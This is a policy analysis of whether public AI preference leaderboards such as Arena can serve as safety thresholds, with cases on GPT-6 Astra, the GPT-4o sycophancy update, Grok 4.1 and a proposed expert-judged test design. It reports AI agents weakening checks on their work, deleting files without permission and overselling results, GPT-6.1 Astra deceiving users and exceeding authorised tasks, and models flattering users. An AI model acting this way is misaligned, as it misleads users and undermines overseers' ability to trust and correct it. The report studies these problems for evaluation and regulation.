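The results were less consistent when Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the best models of a future date. When they predicted a rating from the date and then a benchmark score from the rating, the error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they used the date alone. When they started from training computation instead, adding the rating as an intermediate step increased the error from 11.9 points to 19.7. These error estimates are uncertain because there are few frontier models to test on.

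They then applied the method to Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks and the closest of their tests to a hazardous capability. They forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 55 per cent of the tasks with simple tools and 66 per cent with better ones. This suggests that a rating could serve as an early warning, but the forecast describes a model with a certain lead over the models of early 2025, and they acknowledge that the ratings may have shifted by the time such a model appears.

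### Why the correlation weakens among the leaders

The models in Ren and colleagues' sample ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to Mixtral 8x22B. Almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. A threshold has to separate models that are much more alike. On 22 November 2026, Arena's leader was 222 points above Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, but only 26 points above tenth place.

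A narrower range of ratings weakens the correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same. Let *R*² be the share of the variation in ability that ratings explain across all models, and let *u* be the spread of ratings in a smaller group, divided by the spread across all models. If ability varies as much around the trend in the smaller group as it does elsewhere, ratings explain this share of its variation:

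*R*²*u*² / (1 − *R*² + *R*²*u*²)

With an *R*² of 0.74, the share of variance explained falls to 10 per cent in a group one-fifth as spread out, and to 3 per cent in a group one-tenth as spread out. The rating could therefore reliably distinguish a frontier model from a small one but be almost useless for deciding which of two frontier models was more capable.

The leaders' ratings also contain sampling error, and differences in style and flattery can easily amount to several points. There is therefore little reason to expect the leaders to follow the trend more closely than weaker models do, though the correlation would weaken less if they did.

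### The 1500 rule in October 2026

In IT之家's table for 12–18 October, the score rule covers Gemini 4 Argon and five Claude models (Opus 5.5, Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1), but not OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI had named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also claims leading results in cybersecurity, including 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws.

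Astra's rating in October was at most 1494, the rating of the tenth-place model. IT之家 lists only Chinese models below tenth place and gives no exact figure for Astra. In November Astra was outside the top fifteen, so its rating was 1493 or lower. Its margin of error in October was probably about 7 points. Astra had 2,424 coding votes, and roughly 8,400 to 10,500 votes in total if coding made up the same share of its votes as it did for other leading models.

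All three hypothetical rules would have missed Astra in October. It scored below 1500, ranked outside the top three and was at least 10 points below Claude Opus 4.6, the reference model. The coding table would not have helped, because Astra ranked ninth there with 1542, 8 points behind Opus 4.6.

A trigger based on the text rating would also have come too late to affect Astra's launch, even if the model had ranked first. Arena added Astra to the text leaderboard on 11 September, ten days after OpenAI announced the Critical designation and eight days after it began to release the model.

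A second comparison avoids the problem of Astra's missing rating. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Fable 5 in June, and both had a rating of 1504 in October. With margins of 3 and 4 points, the true gap between them was probably no more than 5 points, so neither would beat the other in more than about 51 per cent of battles. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.6 scores 155.6 and Fable 5 scores 162.5.

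Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.6 on the index is large, equivalent to about five months of progress at the frontier. The best score rose by only 17 points, from 150 to 167, between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra in September 2026. Yet Arena's voters had cast more than 119,000 votes on the two models and showed no clear preference between them.

### How much these cases prove

By OpenAI's standard, Astra needs stronger safeguards even though its rating is below 1500. This disproves the claim that models below 1500 do not need them, but one case does not show how often the rule would fail. Some of the six models above 1500 may be as good as Astra at cyberattacks, and the rule would have been right to cover those. OpenAI applies its levels only to its own models, and nobody can count the false triggers without comparable expert tests of all six.

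A lower threshold could also cover Astra, but it would have covered at least ten other entries in October and fifteen in November. That would be acceptable only if the duty were light.

Other measures of general ability also differ on Astra's position. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, noted that when OpenAI launched the model, it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, below Claude Fable 5.1. The two were level a few days later, after Artificial Analysis had revised the index. The Epoch index is therefore one of several measures of ability, and it does not measure danger directly. OpenAI based its Critical designation on Astra's cyber abilities rather than on a general score, so the case against the rating does not rest only on a disagreement with one index.

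### What ordinary votes leave out

Most people use Arena for everyday requests, which rarely require a hazardous capability. If one battle in a thousand depended on such a capability, and a new model won all of those battles instead of half, its overall win rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points, adding about a third of a rating point. No realistic number of votes would be enough to detect that gain. If these battles were ten times as common, the gain would be about 3.5 points, still less than the margin of error for most new models.

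Even the gain of 3.5 points assumes that voters can recognise the better answer. A program that exploits a security flaw may look the same as one that fails, and a voter would have to run both to find out. If one voter in ten can tell them apart and the others choose at random, a model that is always right will beat a model that is always wrong in only 55 per cent of battles. The gain then shrinks to about a third of a point.

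Text battles also do not test long tasks with software tools, although serious cyberattacks usually require many steps. The tools can matter as much as the model. Pimpale and colleagues gave models a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and allowed them 50 messages per task. With this simple setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The best public setup using the same model solved 62.2 per cent. A regulator would want to know the higher figure, because an attacker could build better tools too, but the model's chat rating would be the same with either setup.

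### How many votes a refusal costs

A model that refuses a dangerous request usually disappoints the person who made it. The main evidence from Arena is a study by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes, which Kireyev (2026) reports in *RAW*. Models normally won 36 per cent of their battles, but only 8 per cent when they refused on ethical grounds. The first figure is below 50 per cent, probably because ties do not count as wins.

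If ties are equally common in both cases, a refusal lowers a model's expected score in that battle by 28 percentage points. A model that refuses in an additional 2 per cent of its battles would then lose about 0.6 percentage points overall, or 4 rating points. In October, that would have moved Claude Fable 5.1, rated 1501, below the threshold without changing its knowledge of pathogens or software flaws.

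The estimate is rough because, as Kireyev points out, Pasch's comparison does not isolate the effect of the refusal. People who make risky requests may vote differently from other users, and the models that refuse most often may be weaker in other ways. A fair comparison needs similar requests to the same model, some refused and some answered.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer an almost identical one later. Kireyev found such cases in old chat records and compared how often users sent another message after each kind of reply. The study covered 15 models, some of them in two datasets, and produced 13 estimates precise enough to use. In seven of these, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points, with the largest effect for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect,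 and the estimate for GPT-4.1 mini was close to zero.

Continuing a conversation is different from voting for a model, since a user who dislikes a refusal may write again to argue with it. One of the six unclear results, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, pointed towards more messages after refusals, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users repeating their requests. Still, the variation suggests that no single correction would remove the effect of refusals from every model's rating, because the effect would depend on the model and on who was using it.

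The wording of a refusal also matters. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale. In these refusals the system said it could not answer, so the results may not fully apply to refusals on safety grounds. But they suggest that a developer could recover some votes by explaining refusals better, without changing what the model refuses or can do.

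### The released model is the wrong one to test

Refusals are a more basic problem for a trigger than style is. A trigger has to show whether a model needs safeguards, so it should be based on the pre-mitigation model, before refusals, filters and other protections are added. Arena's public ratings describe the model after its developer has added these protections, which, if they work, hide the dangerous abilities that the trigger is supposed to detect.

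OpenAI says, for example, that the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Arena's voters presumably rated that version. A voter who asked for help with a sophisticated attack would have seen a refusal, and might have voted for a weaker model that tried to answer. When OpenAI itself tested whether models stay within the limits of an authorised task, it compared them without their production safeguards.

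Rating the released version is a reasonable way to judge whether existing safeguards are good enough when the public can use only that version. But the rating does not help decide whether those safeguards can be removed, and it ignores people with other forms of access. A company's own staff may use the model without some of its filters. If the company publishes the weights, outsiders can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the original version's rating will not measure what the retrained model can do.

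Arena could not solve this by putting pre-mitigation models on its public site, because anonymous visitors would receive the dangerous help that the safeguards are supposed to block. Testing such a model requires selected evaluators and controlled access, which removes most of the advantages of a public leaderboard.

### Does the agent ranking come closer?

Arena launched a separate ranking for agents on 4 June 2026. It uses data from people's real work with models that use tools over many steps, and records what users do as well as what they say they prefer. The signals include whether a user downloads the finished file, expresses disapproval or asks the agent to try again, and how well the agent responds to corrections. In October, Arena reported the overall result as a percentage called net improvement.

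This ranking gave a different picture of the leading models from the text ratings in IT之家's October summary:

| Model | Text rating | Agent score | Agent rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 15.5% ± 4.6 | 1st |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1494 or lower | 13.1% ± 2.4 | 2nd |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1501 | 12.7% ± 2.1 | 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 | 9.3% ± 2.4 | 7th |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | 8.9% ± 1.3 | 8th |

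Opus 5.5 ran at a higher reasoning setting as an agent than on the text board, but the contrast between Astra and Argon is still striking. Astra's lead of 3.8 percentage points is slightly larger than the combined margin of error of about 3.3. Fable 5.1 also clearly beat Fable 5, though the two could not be separated on the text board. Part of that lead may come from Fable 5.1's higher reasoning setting.

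A top-three rule based on this ranking would have covered Astra, as would a threshold of 10 per cent, which five models exceeded. That is an improvement on the text rating, but it is easy to choose a successful threshold after seeing the results. The ranking also could not reliably separate Astra from Claude Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place. It still measures success at ordinary work, so its scores do not show whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

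Its definitions are also changing too quickly for a legal threshold. Until 30 September, the steerability signal measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. Agents therefore had more chances to score well if they made more mistakes, and earned no credit if they made none. Arena now judges as many turns of the conversation as it can. On 12 October it replaced a measure of how quickly agents recovered from failed commands with one that counts failures per command, and reported that many models' scores had shifted.

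Both changes probably improve the measurements. By 22 November Arena had also added several narrower indices, including one for coding. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) draws on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1,487 on it, so a threshold written as a percentage could not apply. Fable 5.2 leads second place by 107 points, compared with a 7-point lead at the top of the text board. The two scales may not be equivalent, but agents' coding results seem easier to tell apart than chat answers.

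### What the Alignment Index measures

On 8 October, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a leaderboard for unrequested actions and false claims. Its purpose is closer to that of a safety measure. It began with over 90,000 agent sessions and 27 models. A popular agent can do badly on it by deleting a file without permission or pretending to have run a test.

Real sessions have an advantage over staged tests because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives this as one reason for examining 8,600 records of real coding work. The researchers used AI judges to look for "overselling", where an agent makes misleading claims about its success, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens checks on its work without permission. They found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of sessions in SWE-chat, the public part of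 their data, and severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent.

At rates like these, Arena has enough data to detect common problems but not to rank similar models precisely. Its first release averaged about 3,300 sessions per model. If 1.9 per cent of a model's sessions contain a serious failure, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, so a model with a true rate of 1.6 per cent could appear worse than one with a true rate of 1.9 per cent.

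Comparisons between models can also be unfair in ways that more data would not fix. In the coding study, each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that comparing them is unreliable. People may give their hardest or least supervised tasks to the agent they trust most, which gives it more opportunities to fail. Arena's index has the same weakness unless Arena assigns agents at random or corrects for the difference in tasks.

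It is also hard to tell why a model failed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, distinguishes ordinary errors from strategic misalignment, in which a model conceals information or exploits a loophole to advance its objective. An agent that wrongly reports that it finished a task may have misread an error message, or it may have hidden the error to appear successful. Both mislead the user, but the second is much more worrying in a system that is supposed to accept human oversight. A count of false claims doesn't separate the two unless the judge can find evidence of why the agent made each claim.

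The most serious failures may be too rare to appear. If an agent causes no disaster in 3,300 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,100, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million sessions would produce around 900 disasters. The index could support a rule requiring an investigation when an agent often exceeds its instructions, but a clean record would be weak evidence that the agent could safely be given more freedom.

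The index also measures what agents do in ordinary work, whereas most company thresholds concern what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. An agent that follows instructions closely and never acts without permission would score well, but the same traits could make it very useful to an attacker if its safeguards failed.

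## How preference tests have influenced release decisions

AI companies also run preference tests on their own users. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. The company can use the result to choose between candidate versions, as Meta could with the private variants it tested before launching Llama 4 Maverick, or to approve a launch for quality because users prefer the new version. It can also treat the result as evidence of safety, but this is harder to justify because users can judge only what they see.

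### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

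Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. OpenAI then ran A/B tests on these. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. At this stage, OpenAI was using preferences to choose between candidates.

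Expert testers then tried the update in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If so, OpenAI overrode a specific objection.

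OpenAI had to weigh these doubts against good results on its automated tests and in the A/B test. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The Decoder attributes the decision to management's focus on engagement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

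The A/B test was formally a test of quality rather than safety. OpenAI ran its safety checks first, and those that could block a launch mostly covered misuse by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI still relied on the A/B result to set aside the only warning it had about the model's behaviour.

### Why the A/B test missed the problem

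The test measured some of the same things the training had rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. An update trained partly to earn more thumbs-up ratings would likely do well on such a test, whether its answers had become more useful or just more agreeable.

A model can score higher by agreeing with a harmful plan. As an invented example, suppose a new version wins 55 per cent of comparisons on ordinary requests, but in one conversation in a hundred the user proposes something reckless. The version wins 80 per cent of those comparisons if it approves of the plan and 30 per cent if it objects. Its overall win rate is then 55.25 per cent if it approves and 54.75 per cent if it objects, so the safer behaviour scores half a percentage point lower. The same problem arises whenever users prefer the harmful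 answer.

A short test also misses effects that build up over time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The A/B test may still have measured users' preferences correctly. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes a Times passage that attributes the hostile reaction to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a minority. The update could have been popular with most users and still unsafe for some.

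Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, is more sympathetic. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release and notes that strange models are common during development, which makes it hard to tell what is wrong with one. A company that stopped a launch whenever something felt off would probably reject many good versions. But a week's delay to investigate a change to a chatbot's personality would have done OpenAI little harm, so even a modest chance that the testers were right should have been enough to justify it.

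OpenAI then changed its approval process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

### Grok 4.1

xAI released Grok 4.1 with a strong preference result and published worse sycophancy figures for it on the same day. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November 2025, in which the company gave preliminary versions to a growing share of users on its website, its mobile apps and X. It ran blind comparisons with the model already in use, and Grok 4.1 won 64.78 per cent of them.

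That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale. xAI does not give the number of comparisons, but even 1,000 would have a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points, so the preference is probably real. However, a margin of 0.01 percentage points, to match the figure's two decimal places, would require about 88 million independent comparisons. The figure may also combine several preliminary versions, and xAI does not say how it counted ties.

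xAI presents the result as evidence of quality and does not say that it decided the launch. The company could also have used the comparisons to choose between preliminary versions, but it does not say that either.

The safety figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which covers two settings, one that reasons before answering ("Thinking") and one that answers directly:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
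|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty rate (MASK) | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 60% | 61% | – |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 87% | 87% | – |
| Hazardous cyber knowledge | 79% | 84% | – |
| Cyberattack tasks (Cybench) | 43% | 39% | – |

In the sycophancy test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The model's rate of agreement nearly tripled in one setting and more than tripled in the other. MASK uses 1,000 questions to compare what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says without that pressure. The 6-percentage-point rise in the Thinking setting is larger than the margin of error of about 4 points, but the 3-point rise in the other setting could be due to chance.

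xAI says in the same document that training had reduced both lying and sycophancy. That could be true if it was comparing Grok 4.1 with an earlier stage of the same model, but the published figures compare it only with Grok 4, which did better on both tests.

People may have preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic, but this has not been established. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that xAI's effort to improve emotional intelligence may have made the model more eager to please. In its August risk framework, xAI (2025) had already named optimisation for human preferences as a possible cause of sycophancy.

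But the evidence for either link is weak. xAI does not name the earlier model in the live comparison, so it may not have been Grok 4. Users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for its livelier writing, or for its accuracy, since xAI also reported fewer factual errors. To find out whether sycophancy made users more likely to choose an answer, xAI would have to compare the win rates of agreeable and disagreeable answers to similar requests.

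### What xAI's safety gate measured

xAI did have a numerical release gate, but it was not based on preferences. Its August framework required a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK. Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 49 per cent, passed by a single point, which is less than the margin of error of about 3 points. The framework set no limit for sycophancy, so no increase in the sycophancy rate could have made the model fail.

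*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A limit that allows a model to lie on almost half of the questions is also very lenient. But outsiders could at least see how close the published result was to the limit. They could not do this with the 64.78 per cent preference, because xAI had not said what result would have stopped the launch.

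The table also shows that a large gain in preference can reveal little about hazardous capabilities. Grok 4 ranked 33rd on the public leaderboard, while Grok 4.1 Thinking ranked first with a rating of 1483. With safeguards removed, its results on the hazardous-capability tests were broadly similar to Grok 4's. Its score for hazardous cyber knowledge rose by 5 percentage points, while its Cybench score fell by the equivalent of fewer than two of the 40 tasks. The rank rule would have applied to Grok 4.1 but not to Grok 4, although the two seem about equally dangerous on these measures.

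OpenAI seems to have had a similar experience. A Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on ChatGPT users' choices between two answers. Early versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

xAI has since given more attention to sycophancy. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it lists sycophancy as a harmful tendency and describes using an AI judge to penalise such tendencies during training. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June makes risk evaluations a precondition for public release and includes feedback from users in its monitoring of released models. This is a sensible order, because user feedback can reveal problems that the evaluations missed without being needed to show that the model is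 safe to release.

### Why OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because of how it behaved in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first.

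NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had nonetheless improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task became difficult. Users would probably have welcomed this, but the published accounts do not report a preference test, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether people would have liked the model better overall.

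A preference test would have been poorly suited to finding these faults. A confident report that a task is finished may satisfy a user even if the agent skipped part of it. To discover the deception, a tester has to compare the report with a record of what the agent did. Unauthorised actions can be just as hard to notice if they produce the result the user wanted.

The decision fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to let behavioural problems block a launch, but it does not show that the GPT-4o episode caused the change, because OpenAI was also responding to recent incidents in which its agents had gained access to outside systems. Hazardous capabilities can also stop a release. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model was good at finding software flaws, and released a more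 restricted version in June.

A preference test can help developers reject a version that users like less, such as one that has become unhelpful or unpleasant to talk to. It cannot rule out harm, and when the harm comes from telling people what they want to hear, that behavior may be the reason the version scored well.

### How internal tests differ from Arena

Lessons from internal tests do not transfer directly to a public leaderboard. An A/B test covers the company's own users making their usual requests, sometimes, in ChatGPT's case, with memory of earlier conversations. It can also be very large: ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a test on 1 per cent of them would have included 5 million people, about the monthly total LMArena reported in January 2026. The company can also observe whether people return, although HH shows a higher return rate is not necessarily a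 good sign.

xAI compared Grok 4.1 with its own previous model, whereas Arena compares each model with many competitors. On Arena's public leaderboard, Grok 4.1 Thinking led the best model from any other company by 31 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 54 per cent. In xAI's test, the win rate against the previous model was almost 65 per cent. If two companies each reported that users preferred their new model to its predecessor 65 per cent of the time, a regulator could not tell from those results which new model was better.

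For a regulator, the biggest difference between a company's internal preference test and Arena is who controls the test. In an internal test, the company chooses the users, the length of the test and the measure of success, and it can keep a disappointing result secret. Arena sets these conditions for public models and publishes their scores. But developers can still train models to please Arena's voters, so a high public rating can have the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to the approval of the GPT-4o update.

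## How a comparison-based trigger could be designed

Many weaknesses of public preference ratings come from conditions a regulator could control in its own test, such as the opponents, tasks, judges and model version. The strongest comparison-based trigger would keep the blind choice between two answers and replace almost everything else.

### A frozen panel of references

The regulator would first choose perhaps six reference models that experts have already tested for one danger, such as help with cyberattacks. Some should clearly need safeguards, some should clearly not need them, and at least two should be borderline. An operator would keep a copy of each model's weights, system prompt, tools and reasoning setting. No company could then alter or withdraw a reference, and new releases would not change the mix of opponents.

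Companies with closed models might refuse to hand over the weights, but the operator may not need them. It can run each reference model once on a fixed set of tasks and store the answers. This also accounts for later improvements in the software tools that models use. Experts who judged a reference model harmless in 2025 judged it with the tools of 2025. The stored answers come from the model with those tools, so the operator can compare them with the answers of a new model using today's best tools. Stored answers do not work for conversations or for tasks that the operator adds later.

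The panel could also include work by people. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks, compared models with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, specialists in each occupation ranked the finished work without labels showing who had produced it. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

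A threshold based on human performance is easier to interpret than one based on other models. It is hard to know what a 30-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 implies, but a model's ability to match working virologists at troubleshooting experiments is clearly relevant to biological risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes expert performance as a natural threshold for this reason. If novices using a model still perform far below experts on a key task, that is evidence that the task remains an obstacle for them.

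The panel would become less useful as models improved. Once a new model beats every reference 95 per cent of the time, further progress can raise its win rate only slightly, and its rating becomes imprecise. The operator would have to add stronger references without changing what the threshold means.

### How repeated references link two dates

An exam board that sets a new paper every year has a similar problem. If the average mark rises, the candidates may be better or the paper may be easier. The board can find out which by repeating some of last year's questions. If this year's candidates do no better on those questions than last year's did, the new paper was probably easier.

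Reference models can do the job of the repeated questions. Suppose the operator runs the test in March and again in September:

| Model | March rating | September rating before linking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 1400 | 1411 | +11 |
| Reference B | 1450 | 1463 | +13 |
| Reference C | 1500 | 1512 | +12 |
| New model | – | 1520 | – |

The reference models are the same as before, so the scale has moved up by about 12 points. On the March scale, the new model's rating is 1508.

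Suppose that C had risen by 36 points instead of 12. The average change would be 20 points, which would put the new model at exactly 1500. But A and B changed by similar amounts, so the problem is more likely to be with C. Perhaps the operator set it up incorrectly, or the judges have learned to recognise its style. The operator could drop C, as an exam board drops a repeated question that has leaked, which would return the new model to 1508. The operator needs to write the rule for dropping a reference in advance, because otherwise it could choose the result by choosing which reference to drop. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, links its capability scores through ten anchor benchmarks and includes a formal test for drift in the link.

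A single reference would not reveal whether the scale had stretched. If the judges became more careful, the better answer would win more often, and A and C might move from 100 points apart to 120 although neither had changed. With two references at different levels, the operator can correct for stretching as well as for a shift. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also fixes two models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

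Each link adds some error. If the three references have independent margins of 6 points on both dates, the margin on the estimated shift is about 5 points after one link and about 10 after four. The operator should therefore keep old references for as long as they can still win a reasonable share of comparisons.

### Which tasks to set and who should judge them

The comparisons would use a fixed set of tasks, all drawn from the risk area that the trigger covers. On Arena, everyday requests far outnumber the few that depend on a hazardous capability. Fixing the tasks would also prevent changes in what people ask from affecting the rating.

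Part of the task set should be secret so that developers can't train on it. If a new model led the references by 60 points on the published tasks but by only 20 on the secret ones, its developer had probably trained on the published tasks. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can see every task the operator sends, so the operator would have to run the model itself or replace the secret tasks after each test. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the tasks are sensible, so the regulator would need independent reviewers who could see them.

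Many dangerous tasks do not need judges. For example, the operator can run a program in an isolated system to find out whether it exploits a software flaw. Comparison is more useful for work with no simple test, such as advice on a failed experiment or a plan for a long operation. Judges should also record whether each answer would work, because a tie could mean that both answers are useless or that both are dangerous.

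Recruiting and paying judges would remove two of Arena's weaknesses. Nobody could join to help a particular model, and experts would notice errors that most visitors miss. But these judges are slow to produce results. In *GDPval*, each comparison took over an hour on average, and judges made nine per task, or 1,980 for each model.

By the earlier formula, 1,980 decisive comparisons give a margin of about 15 points. But nine comparisons on the same task are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands the task may misunderstand it every time. If each task contributed only as much information as one comparison, the margin would be about 46 points. Adding tasks would therefore improve precision more than adding judges for the same tasks.

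Experts also disagree with each other. In *GDPval*, specialists agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time and with an automated grader 66 per cent of the time. The grader is much cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts. Extra comparisons can average out random disagreement but can't remove a preference that the experts share.

Presentation still affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 48 per cent for PowerPoint files but only 14 per cent for plain text, where GPT-5 reached 22 per cent. The text tasks came from different occupations, so format may not explain the whole gap. A trigger for biological risk should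 probably use plain text, because attractive layout does not make a weapon easier to build.

The comparisons weren't perfectly blind either. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An operator could convert every answer to a standard format, but heavier rewriting might change the substance.

### Testing the model without its safeguards

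The operator should test the pre-mitigation model, because even attackers with few resources can get around safety training. The Frontier Model Forum describes keeping "low-refusal" versions for this purpose. The operator would then hold a model with few protections and dangerous answers to the test tasks, so it would need strong security and carefully vetted judges.

The model also needs tools and good instructions. In *GDPval*, better prompting raised GPT-5's win rate against human work by 5 percentage points, which corresponds to about 35 rating points when the two sides are nearly even. An operator that put little effort into the setup could therefore miss a model that should cross the threshold. The operator should try several setups and use the strongest, although attackers may still find a better one after release.

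An independent operator would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when the organization running a leaderboard sells services to the companies it ranks. The regulator could fund the operator through a fixed fee on developers, so its income would not depend on the results. The operator would test only the version the developer planned to release, and record a digital fingerprint of the weights to check that the released version was identical to the tested one. If the developer asked for a second test, the operator would pool both sets of comparisons, because letting the developer choose between them would reward luck.

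The operator would still depend on the developer to supply a version without safeguards. The developer could deliberately weaken that version, and the operator might struggle to detect this without access to training records or staff.

### Writing the decision rule

Suppose the threshold is a rating of 1500 and the operator measures a new model at 1494, with a 95 per cent margin of 9 points either way. The model avoids the trigger if the rule uses the measured rating, but meets it if the rule uses the upper end of the interval, 1503. The regulator therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the result.

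The choice is clearer given that the true rating has about a 10 per cent chance of being at least 1500. This estimate uses a flat prior, meaning that all true ratings are considered equally likely before the test. The standard error is 9/1.96, or 4.6 points, which puts the threshold 1.3 standard errors above the measured rating.

For now, assume that models need safeguards exactly when their true rating reaches 1500. By the earlier cost rule, the developer should then act if a missed trigger is at least about 9.5 times as bad as a false one. The relative costs determine the lowest measured rating that should activate the trigger:

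| Cost of a miss relative to a false trigger | Act if the chance exceeds | Lowest measured rating that activates the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1500 |
| 10 times | 9.1% | 1494 |
| 39 times | 2.5% | 1491 |
| 99 times | 1% | 1489 |

A regulator that compares a model's measured rating with a threshold of 1500 treats a miss and a false trigger as equally bad. If it uses the upper end of a 95 per cent interval instead, it treats a miss as 39 times as bad as a false trigger. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 1500 would mean treating a false trigger as 39 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to defend for a severe danger.

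The flat prior is also a choice. Suppose similar models usually have true ratings around 1480, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A measurement of 1494 is then more likely to be an overestimate, and the chance that the model's true rating reaches 1500 falls to about 2 per cent. If similar models are usually around 1510, the chance rises to about 22 per cent. A regulator could use the ratings of similar models in this way, but developers would argue about which models were similar, so a flat prior may be easier to enforce.

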